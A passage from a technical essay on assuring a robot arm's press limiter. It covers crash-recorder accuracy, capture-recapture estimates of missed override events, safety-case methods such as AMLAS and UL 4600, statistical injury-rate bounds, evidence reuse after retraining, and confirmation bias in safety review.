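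In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and set its share of the damages at $243 million. Tesla (2025) asked for a new trial, arguing partly that the evidence about its data handling was irrelevant to whether the car was defective and had prejudiced the jury. Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*). Tesla's appeal was still pending in autumn 2026. The plaintiffs argue that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*), while Tesla blames his recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

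An engineer can learn from the case without deciding whether anyone hid anything, because a record the company can't find helps an investigator no more than one it refuses to hand over. The clip cell's owner should regularly pick a known event, such as last month's test of the limiter, and have someone retrieve its full record using only the incident number.

Investigators should also copy a damaged recorder's storage before switching it on. A forensic engineer for the plaintiffs warned that powering up the Autopilot computer could start software updates and other automatic processes, which might overwrite the snapshot.

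In the same case, an automatic record led Tesla to withdraw a technician's testimony. The technician had stated that he never powered on the Autopilot computer when he examined the car's parts for the police, but Tesla found evidence that the computer had transmitted data at the time.

### How accurate the recorded numbers are

A complete and available record can still contain wrong numbers. Event data recorders in cars are a good test case because researchers can crash a car fitted with laboratory instruments and compare the recorder's readings with those from the instruments.

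The recorders measure speed before a crash accurately. *Validation of Event Data Recorders in High Severity Full‑Frontal Crash Tests* (2013) found an average error of 0.58 kilometres an hour, or 1.0%, in 41 cars that hit a barrier head-on. *Accuracy of 2016-2022 EDRs in IIHS Crash Tests* (2024) tested newer cars from 15 brands and also found the recorded speeds accurate, to within the usual tolerance of 4%.

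Event data recorders are worse at measuring how much a crash changes the car's speed, which investigators use to judge its severity. *Validation of Event Data Recorders in Side-Impact Crash Tests* (2014) examined 75 recorders and found that they understated the sideways change in speed by 13.8% on average. In *Comparing Event Data Recorder Data (EDR) in Front/Rear Collisions* (2024), Fix, Wilkinson and Siegmund estimate that about 10–13% of the speed changes recorded in real collisions may be off by more than 10%.

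One cause of large errors in event data recorders (EDRs) is clipping, which happens when an impact exceeds the sensor's range. *Accuracy of 2016-2022 EDRs in IIHS Crash Tests* notes that earlier research linked clipping to errors of more than 10%. Like EDRs, the Therac-25's ion chambers gave their least reliable readings during the most severe events.

Laboratory instruments can be wrong too. In some of the 2024 tests where only a quarter of the car's front struck the barrier, the recorder's readings differed sharply from the instruments'. Overhead video of these outliers matched the recorder more closely.

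People also relied on these recorders before anyone had published good evidence of their accuracy. According to *A Compendium of Passenger Vehicle Event Data Recorder Literature*, the first paper on the subject, in 1999, gave tolerances of 4% for speed and 10% for the change in speed but included no instrumented tests. Later tests mostly supported the figure for speed. An engineer should ask the maker of the clip cell's force sensor for similar tests. If the sensor read 13.8% low, it would record a 140-newton press as 121 newtons, and a 160-newton press would appear to be within the cap.

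The crash tests checked speeds, seat belts and airbags. They are good evidence that recorders can store physical measurements accurately, but they didn't test whether a recorder correctly identifies who was in control.

### Estimating how many events are missing

A single log can't show how many events it missed, but comparing two independent records can give an estimate. Ecologists use this method, capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many in a second catch have marks.

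Suppose the clip cell's log contains 80 overrides in a month. A reviewer watches the video without looking at the log and finds 50, of which 40 are also in the log. The log therefore caught 40 of the reviewer's 50, or 80%. If it caught the same share of all overrides, the total is 80/0.8 = 100. In general,

*N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂/*m*

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of events in the two records and *m* is the number in both. Here that gives 80 × 50/40 = 100. The two records contain 80 + 50 − 40 = 90 different events between them, so an estimated 10 are in neither.

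The estimate is rough because the numbers are small. A standard small-sample correction barely changes it, but gives a 95% range of about 90 to 109.

The method also assumes that the records are independent, meaning that an event missing from one is no more likely to be missing from the other. This is often untrue. Brief overrides are easy for both a log and a reviewer to miss, and so are overrides behind the panel. Suppose the month really had 200 overrides, half of them obvious and half hard to detect:

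| | Overrides | In the log | Found on video | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 100 | 90 | 60 | 54 |
| Hard to detect | 100 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 200 | 110 | 70 | 56 |

The formula gives 110 × 70/56, or about 138 overrides, instead of 200. The log appears to have recorded 56/70, or 80%, of overrides, when it recorded 55%. The video reviewer mostly found obvious events, which the log also tended to record, so the matches overstated the log's completeness.

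The size of this error depends on how strongly the two records tend to miss the same events. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of all events that each record catches, and *p*₁₂ is the share that both catch, the formula gives *p*₁*p*₂/*p*₁₂ of the true total. In this example, that is 0.55 × 0.35/0.28, or 69%. When the misses are independent, *p*₁₂ equals *p*₁*p*₂ and the formula gives the true total.

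Separating the obvious events from the hard ones would fix the error here. The formula gives 90 × 60/54 = 100 for the obvious group and 20 × 10/2 = 100 for the hard group. But the hard group's estimate rests on only two matches, so with real data it could easily be far off. Separating the groups also doesn't help with any kind of event that neither record can detect.

The most serious mistake is to use the times in the log to choose which video to review. Every event the reviewer finds will then be in the log, and the log will appear complete. The reviewer should instead watch randomly chosen hours and compare the events seen only with the log entries from those hours.

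Errors in matching push the estimate the other way. If the clocks disagree and the engineer fails to recognise four of the 40 shared events as matches, the estimate rises from 100 to 80 × 50/36, or about 111.

The same method can test a bypass register, a plant's list of the protections its staff suspend. Suppose the register has 30 entries for the year, the control system logged 45 signals that someone forced to a fixed value, and 18 events appear in both. The estimated total is 30 × 45/18 = 75 bypasses, of which the register contains 40%. The true total is probably higher, because a technician who fits an unauthorised jumper wire is unlikely to record it, and the wire won't appear in the control system as a forced signal. Since bypassing is so common in German factories, an almost empty register should make an auditor suspicious.

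Staged events avoid the problem of independence. A technician could trip the limiter, press the stop button and fit a jumper wire at random times while the cell is locked and empty, then check which events reached the log. If 18 of 20 did, the log catches about 90% of events of those kinds. The staff who keep the log shouldn't know when the tests will happen, or they may take more care than usual.

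### What would have happened without the override

Even a perfect count of overrides wouldn't show how many injuries they prevented. A bent clip caused the 65 refusals in the clip cell's sample record, so they prevented no injuries, but a single refusal on another clip might have saved someone's fingers.

Some blocked actions are better evidence of prevented harm than others. The hard limits on the neonatal pumps blocked some doses that were 7 to 29 times the maximum. An overdose that large would be likely to cause harm, though a nurse might have noticed it in time without the limit. A worker stopping the arm because it "looked wrong" is much weaker evidence.

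The engineer can test some of these cases by replaying them. Suppose workers stopped the arm 60 times in a month. The engineer picks 30 of the stops at random, recreates each one in the locked cell with a dummy hand, and lets the policy continue. If the arm presses the dummy in six of the replays, about 12 of the 60 stops probably prevented a press on a hand-sized object in the dummy's position. With only 30 replays, the 95% range is about six to 22 stops.

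A dummy can't pull its hand away, so some of those 12 people might have avoided the press anyway. If the policy acts partly at random, a replay can't reproduce exactly what it would have done, so the engineer should run each replay several times.

The absence of an override is just as hard to interpret. In the Tesla case, the recovered video shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead. At 62 miles an hour, the speed Insurance Journal gives, the car would cover those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Tesla's lawyer argued that McGee would have had plenty of time to react if he had been paying attention, while the plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the car had failed to warn him that the road was ending. The recording is good evidence of what the car detected, but it can't show whether a warning would have made McGee look up and brake in time.

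Researchers can compare systems better by counting harm instead of overrides. Lin and colleagues cite a study that compared crashes over 7.14 million miles of driverless travel by Waymo, an automated taxi company, with estimates for human drivers on similar trips. Counting crashes avoids guessing what each override prevented. But severe crashes are so rare that it can take hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate a difference, and the mileage data came from Waymo itself. Lin and colleagues accept that operators often have to be involved because they have the best data, and recommend independent replication where possible.

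### Rewarding low counts

If a factory pays a bonus for fewer overrides, the easiest way to earn it is to record fewer. Suppose the clip cell has 100 overrides in the month before the bonus begins and 100 in the month after, but the log falls from 80 entries to 50. To management, this looks like an improvement of more than a third. If a video reviewer again finds 50 overrides, but only 25 of them are in the log, the estimated total is still 50 × 50/25 = 100, and the share of overrides logged has fallen from 80% to 50%.

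People can also lower the count by making the machine more dangerous, which is worse than under-recording. With the quick presses described earlier, 2.7% of crooked clips are still unseated after three attempts and trigger a refusal. If a manager raises the cap from three attempts to five, only 0.24% do. This cuts refusals by 91%, but it also lets the machine press a trapped hand two more times.

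Companies that publish their figures face similar pressure, because leaving out disengagements as "unnecessary" makes them look better. That doesn't prove they leave them out for this reason. When a robot maker advertises a low number of interventions per hour, a buyer should also ask what it counts as an intervention, which hours it includes, and whether anyone has checked the log against an independent record.

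It is safer to reward teams for the quality of their records. The factory could reward a team for logging a high share of the overrides that a reviewer finds independently, however many there are. A worker who stops the arm and logs the stop then helps the team's score, even if the stop turns out to have been unnecessary. Engineers can still try to reduce overrides by improving the policy, but they should judge their progress by the estimated total and keep the cap and the definition of an override unchanged.

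## Building a safety case from the limit and the records

Before the clip cell starts work, someone has to decide whether it is safe enough to run. The limiter's design, the failure-rate calculation and the override records each provide part of the evidence for that decision. A safety case combines them into one argument that a reviewer can check and challenge.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

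A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the limiter blocks a fourth press". Evidence is a test result, calculation or record that supports the claim, and the argument is the reasoning for why that evidence is enough. If the limiter blocked every fourth press in a test last week, the argument must still include reasons to expect it to do so next year.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) adopts a widely used definition from a UK Ministry of Defence standard: a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. A case for the clip cell therefore wouldn't cover the same arm pressing a sharper part.

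Engineers often draw the argument as a tree. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) explains that in the Goal Structuring Notation, which Kelly developed in 1998, the top claim splits into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. The tree makes unsupported claims easier to find.

### The case for the clip cell

The safety case applies to one cell, one type of clip, and the versions in the sample override record: policy 5.2, limiter program 1.4 and limit settings 9. Its top claim is that repeated pressing will not injure a person in this cell. No test can show that the injury rate is exactly zero, so the company also needs a numerical target. Suppose it chooses less than one injury per million operating hours (10⁻⁶ per hour).

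The top claim could be false because the limiter counts the wrong thing, the cap is too high, the limiter fails, the arm stops in a dangerous position, or someone has bypassed the limiter. Any of these could also go unnoticed. Each supporting claim rules out one of these problems:

| Supporting claim | Test or analysis | Strongest doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The limiter caps the right quantity | Comparison of count, impulse and energy, with separate limits on the force and length of each press | The policy might push in a way that the switch doesn't count, such as leaning sideways on a clip |
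| 2. Three presses is a justified cap | Trials of how many presses good clips need; force and pressure measurements on an artificial hand | Nobody has tested whether three such presses in a few seconds injure a real hand |
| 3. The limiter works when needed | Failure-rate calculation; staged requests for a fourth press; deliberate faults in its sensors and wiring | A design error might appear only in a situation nobody staged |
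| 4. The arm ends in a safe state | Trips at random moments, with a force gauge in place of the hand | A power failure in mid-press could prevent the retreat and lock the arm on the hand |
| 5. Bypasses are rare and short | Comparison of the bypass register with the control system's log; surprise inspections | An unauthorised jumper wire appears in neither record |
| 6. The records would reveal a failure | Staged events and review of randomly chosen video | Both methods can miss events out of the camera's view that nobody thought to stage |

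Claim 2 is the weakest because the trials can show that a fourth press rarely helps, but not that the first three are harmless. As calculated earlier, even one press could exceed the published pressure limit for a hand.

The engineer could use a gentler press or a blunter clip, then measure again. Otherwise, the engineer should narrow the top claim to something like "no clip will receive more than three presses without seating, each below 140 newtons". The manager who approves the cell would then know that three presses on a hand might still injure someone.

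Claim 1 also depends on a choice other designers might make differently. Zhang and colleagues describe "energy tanks", which limit how much energy a robot's controller can put into its surroundings. A tank could limit repetition if it didn't refill between presses, but it would depend on sensors just as the energy total considered earlier does.

### AMLAS and the learned policy

Most of the safety case concerns the limiter, because the limiter has to work whatever the policy commands. In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues' method for building a safety case for a learned component, that component may need less assurance if one that isn't learned backs it up.

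AMLAS has six stages. Engineers first decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned component must meet, then translate them into measurable ones. Next, they justify the data, the training and the verification, which uses data kept separate from development. In the last stage, they install the component and test the whole system. Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking system, reports 34 items of evidence from the full process. Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi (2025), in *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems*, report the use of AMLAS in healthcare, automotive and aerospace projects.

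For the clip cell, the first stage might require the policy to seat 99% of good clips within three presses and to request no press after the third. The second stage would specify the lighting and clip positions in which the policy must meet those requirements. AMLAS also requires a log of erroneous outputs, which should include the limiter's refusals.

AMLAS doesn't require a limit on how often a component may repeat an output. It was written mainly for supervised learning, especially classification, and in most of its examples outputs are judged one at a time, such as the box a detector draws around a pedestrian. One example combines several camera frames, but only to correct detection errors. If presses were judged one at a time, thirty of them could each be a correct response to an unseated clip.

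*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to policies trained by trial and error. Its example is closer to a repetition limit because a simulated delivery vehicle may stay for at most 20 time steps in zones that could damage its cargo. The vehicle must also reach a goal without hitting an obstacle.

However, they compared averages with this cap. In 500 random trials the vehicle spent an average of 15.5 steps per mission in the zones, which they took as meeting the requirement. Like the average budgets discussed earlier, this figure doesn't show how many missions went over the cap. In 250 harder trials that started near the obstacle, even the average, 23.5 steps, was over the cap, and Imrie and colleagues advised revising the training and test plans.

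The vehicle's policy received 48 range-sensor readings but not the time it had already spent in the zones, so it lacked the same kind of information as a clip-pressing policy that doesn't receive the count. Imrie and colleagues extend the error log to cover sequences of states, which the clip cell needs, and suggest adding a safety filter if problems persist.

The full clip-cell case also has to cover people, power failures and bypasses, which are outside AMLAS. The same research programme at York later published SACE, guidance for whole systems. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* describes SACE's eight stages as sitting above AMLAS and covering the system in its environment.

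### UL 4600 and safety performance indicators

UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for the safety of autonomous products, mainly vehicles. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) explains that the standard lists claims for manufacturers to support but doesn't prescribe how to test them. For example, to claim that a vehicle's perception works acceptably, a manufacturer must give at least the rates of missed objects and false detections.

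*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) requires a valid argument to have evidence for every claim and to base that evidence on objective data. Claim 2 in the clip cell's safety case fails the first requirement until someone tests repeated presses or the engineer narrows the claim.

According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), UL 4600 also bases safety on a product's overall risk, and adding up the separate risks is highly recommended. If, as in the earlier failure-rate calculation, the limiter has to protect a hand once every two years, and every failure to do so injures someone, hidden hardware faults contribute about 0.25 × 10⁻⁶ injuries per hour. If workers bypass the limiter 1% of the time, that adds 0.57 × 10⁻⁶. The total, 0.82 × 10⁻⁶, is just within the company's target.

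If workers bypass the limiter 10% of the time, the total is about 6 × 10⁻⁶, six times the target. To meet the target, they would have to keep bypasses below about 1.3% of operating time, even if design errors added nothing. Spending money on a safe mode for clearing jams would therefore probably do more good than spending it on a better relay.

A safety case can become out of date after approval. UL 4600 therefore requires safety performance indicators, measurements that a company monitors to check that the case still holds. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, object that published examples often leave out how an indicator contributes to safety. In the clip cell, the engineer could link each indicator to a claim and a response:

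| Indicator | Illustrative threshold | Claim tested | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth presses on an unseated clip | Any | 3 | Stop the cell |
| Lockouts per 1,000 crooked clips | More than 10 | 2 and 5 | Check the policy before workers start bypassing the limiter |
| Operating time with the limiter bypassed | More than 1% | 5 | Stop the cell and find out why |
| Staged events missing from the log | More than 1 in 10 | 6 | Repair the recorder and recalculate the injury rate |

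If the first indicator stays at zero, either the limiter may be working or the switch that counts presses may have failed. Ratiu and colleagues propose "meta" indicators to monitor whether the other indicators perform as expected. For the clip cell, a technician could stage a fourth press in the empty cell every month and check that the indicator registers it.

None of these papers describes a UL 4600 requirement to count repeated actions. Adding up the risks from different hazards doesn't measure one person's total exposure to a single hazard, and the engineer would have to add a press count on their own initiative.

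### Newer safety cases for AI and robots

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents two reusable arguments for cars that take instructions in words, one to show that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one to show that it accepts safe ones. The paper considers nine driving scenarios, such as changing lanes and reversing, and includes a safety case for SimLingo, a driving model that runs in a simulator.

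Both patterns assess an instruction by the situation in which the car receives it. They would work for the clip cell only if the description of the situation included the press count, which the policy needs for the same reason.

Flexible learned behaviour is hard to certify in factories because the certification system was built for predictable machines. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) calls this one of the core barriers to industrial use, and suggests asking whether safety-certified control layers can constrain a learned model's decisions. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) also argues for protections outside the model, partly because real training data rarely contain catastrophic failures. The clip cell's limiter is one such protection.

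*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), from a German project, had already proposed safety cases for such machines. It objected that European machinery standards at the time did not consider learned software for safety-relevant functions, and proposed that manufacturers argue for the measures they had chosen instead of following simple rules tied to an integrity level. The clip cell can use both approaches, with an integrity level for the limiter's hardware and an argument for everything else.

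According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop some of the most capable general AI models, also include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have drafted templates. A safety case can use an "inability" argument, that the system can't cause the harm in question, or a "control" argument, that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the system tried to cause it. A motor too weak to hurt anyone would support an inability argument for the clip cell, while the limiter supports something closer to a control argument.

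A general-purpose robot would need a much broader safety case. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot cleaning a kitchen, which must know not to mix bleach and ammonia. A repetition limit would not help, because mixing them once is enough to do harm. For humanoids, the claim about a safe state is also harder to support. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that key safety standards had fallen behind the technology.

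### How many hours without an injury are enough

Suppose that the cell runs for *n* hours without injuring anyone. If injuries happen independently at a constant rate *λ*, the chance of having none in that time is e^(−*λn*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

e^(−*λn*) = 0.05, so *λ* = ln 20/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains such claims, if the true rate were above this bound, the chance of *n* hours without an injury would be less than 5%. The probability that the true rate is below the bound also depends on what the engineer had reason to believe beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

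To show an injury rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the company needs 3 million hours of operation without an injury. One cell running day and night would take about 342 years to reach that total. If one injury occurred, the required total would rise to about 4.7 million hours.

These figures assume that the log records every injury. If it catches only a share *c* of them, recorded injuries occur at the rate *cλ*, and the upper bound becomes

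*λ* ≈ 3/(*cn*)

If the log misses half the injuries, *c* is 0.5 and the company needs 6 million hours. The share *c* is uncertain. In the earlier example, the log caught 18 of 20 staged events, or 90%, but the 95% lower bound on its true share is about 72%. Using 72% for *c* raises the requirement from 3 million to about 4.2 million hours and gives at least 90% confidence in the combined result. This calculation assumes that the log catches real injuries as reliably as staged events, though a worker may not report a bruise.

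The hours also have to come from conditions like those in the claim. Three million hours in locked, empty cells would show almost nothing about a cell where workers reach behind the panel. *CUBICS* (2026) calls it impractical to demonstrate safety from rare catastrophes in automated driving by mileage alone, and estimates failure rates separately for different situations. For the clip cell, the engineer could count the hours when someone is within reach separately.

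Another problem is counting clustered events as if they were independent. Thirty presses on one trapped hand are a single accident, and thousands of successful presses on identical panels are not thousands of independent tests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlations between failures can, in the worst case, make reliability claims dangerously optimistic.

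*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) models an assessor who doubts that failures are independent. As failure-free operation continues, the assessor's worst-case confidence rises at first but eventually falls, because an unreliable system can also produce a clean record during a long run of easy conditions.

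The same paper explains why a record needs to show what kind of failure occurred. A safety monitor can intervene unnecessarily or fail to intervene when it should. In one of its calculations, a monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then fails once. An assessor who considers the type of failure needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor who ignores it. With weaker starting evidence, no number of correct decisions is enough.

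Salako and Muhammad chose these numbers for illustration, but the point applies to the clip cell. A log entry containing only "limiter error" could mean that the limiter blocked a harmless second press or allowed a dangerous fourth one, so the entry should show which occurred.

An engineer can test claim 3 much faster by staging requests for a fourth press. If the limiter blocks all *n* requests, the 95% upper bound on its chance of failing at each request is also about 3/*n*. At 10 seconds each, 3,000 blocked requests take just over eight hours and put that bound at about one in 1,000. This tests the limiter's logic but can't reveal a relay that will stick in five years, so the hardware claim still depends on failure data for the limiter's components.

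### What evidence survives retraining

The 3 million hours have to come from the same policy. If the company retrains the policy every month, each version runs for only about 730 hours per cell, so it would need about 4,100 cells to collect enough hours. Salako and Muhammad restrict their results to the periods between significant software updates, and AMLAS requires engineers to repeat the deployment stage for each update. A company that retrains often therefore has to base its case mainly on the limiter.

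*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* distinguishes updates that keep a component's interface the same, which may need only local checks, from those that change its boundaries and could invalidate several claims. In the clip cell, the policy's interface lets it receive the press count and move the arm only by sending commands through the limiter. If a retrained policy gets a new route to the motors, most of the safety case no longer holds.

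*Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes an earlier method that marks each part of a safety case "reuse", "recheck" or "revise" after a change. Here is how this could work for the clip cell after a new policy is installed and the limiter stays the same:

| Evidence | After retraining | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure rate of the limiter | Reuse | The parts are the same |
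| Staged requests for a fourth press | Reuse | The limiter's program and settings are the same |
| Staged-event tests of the log | Reuse | The recorder and its sensors are the same |
| Choice of quantity to cap | Recheck | The new policy may push in ways the switch doesn't count |
| Stop tests with a force gauge | Recheck | The arm may approach or retreat along a different path |
| Bypass rate | Recheck | More lockouts would tempt workers to bypass the limiter |
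| Share of clips seated within three presses | Revise | This depends directly on the policy |
| Injury-free hours for the whole cell | Revise | The old policy produced them |

Rechecking everything at once could be expensive. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) suggests labelling evidence in advance with the cost of producing it again, then prioritising rechecks by that cost and by the evidence's importance to safety. The engineer could rerun the simulations automatically and save the technicians' time for the stop tests.

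Hours run under the old policy can still count if the new policy causes injuries no more often than the old one. In that case, if nobody was hurt in *n*₁ hours before the change or *n*₂ hours after it, the upper bound on the new policy's injury rate is 3/(*n*₁ + *n*₂) per hour. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) examines this "no-worse-than" assumption with a conservative Bayesian method, using the example of an automated vehicle driving in the same city in different seasons.

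The assumption is much harder to defend for a retrained policy. Training it to seat more clips could also make it press sooner, before a worker has moved their hand away. The engineer can compare both policies on the same simulated clips, but the comparison won't show whether the new policy is as safe around people unless some simulations include hands.

If the company raises the limiter's cap from three presses to five, the policy's training data are still useful, but the engineer has to justify the new cap and repeat the staged requests.

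### Confirmation bias

The people who write a safety case often designed the system and want it approved, so *Assurance 2.0* (2020) calls confirmation bias a natural concern. People tend to interpret information in ways that support what they already believe. For example, an engineer might stage 3,000 requests for a fourth press without checking whether a glove can trip the seating sensor.

*Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a review of earlier research, reports this bias in software testing, where testers tend to design and run more tests that confirm a program works as expected than tests that could reveal failures. The review also links the bias to more defects in finished software. A safety case built on one-sided tests will have the same gaps as those tests, though the review doesn't show that writing a safety case makes the bias worse.

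Reviewers can also easily overlook a mistake in a formal argument if they expect the formulas to be correct. Imrie and colleagues use the code 2 for a collision and 3 for reaching the goal, but their printed formulas swap the two codes. Read literally, one formula requires the vehicle to hit the obstacle in at least 60% of missions. Their reported results fit the intended meaning, so this is probably a slip in writing the paper.

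Outside reviewers are a good defence, but *Assurance 2.0* notes that they usually get involved only occasionally and towards the end. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), which explores using language models to review safety cases, describes manual review as slow and demanding, with some cases running to hundreds of pages. A language model could check more pages, but if it receives only the written case, it may miss the hazards the writers missed.

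*Assurance 2.0* proposes that writers search for objections, or "defeaters", from the start and record each one along with the reply. *Defeater Cards* (2026) is about describing and managing defeaters. Writers can also prepare a counter-case, which argues that the top claim is false.

Few practitioners appear to use the full method. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), five participants had experience questioning an argument's structure, but no more than two had used Assurance 2.0. Some participants said assessing their confidence in a case helped reduce confirmation bias. These are people's accounts of their own work, so we can't tell from them whether the methods find more faults. A better test would be to give several teams the same safety case with planted faults, ask half of them to write a counter-case, and compare how many faults each group finds.

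A counter-case for the clip cell would start from the claim that repeated pressing will injure someone, then look for the easiest way that could happen. The cap applies to each clip separately, so the policy can still move on to the next clip. If the clips are 4 centimetres apart, a trapped hand about 8 centimetres wide could cover two of them and receive six presses even with the limiter working. The count in claim 1 is therefore wrong. Clips within a hand's width of each other should share a cap of three, and the limiter should clear their shared count only when all of them have seated.
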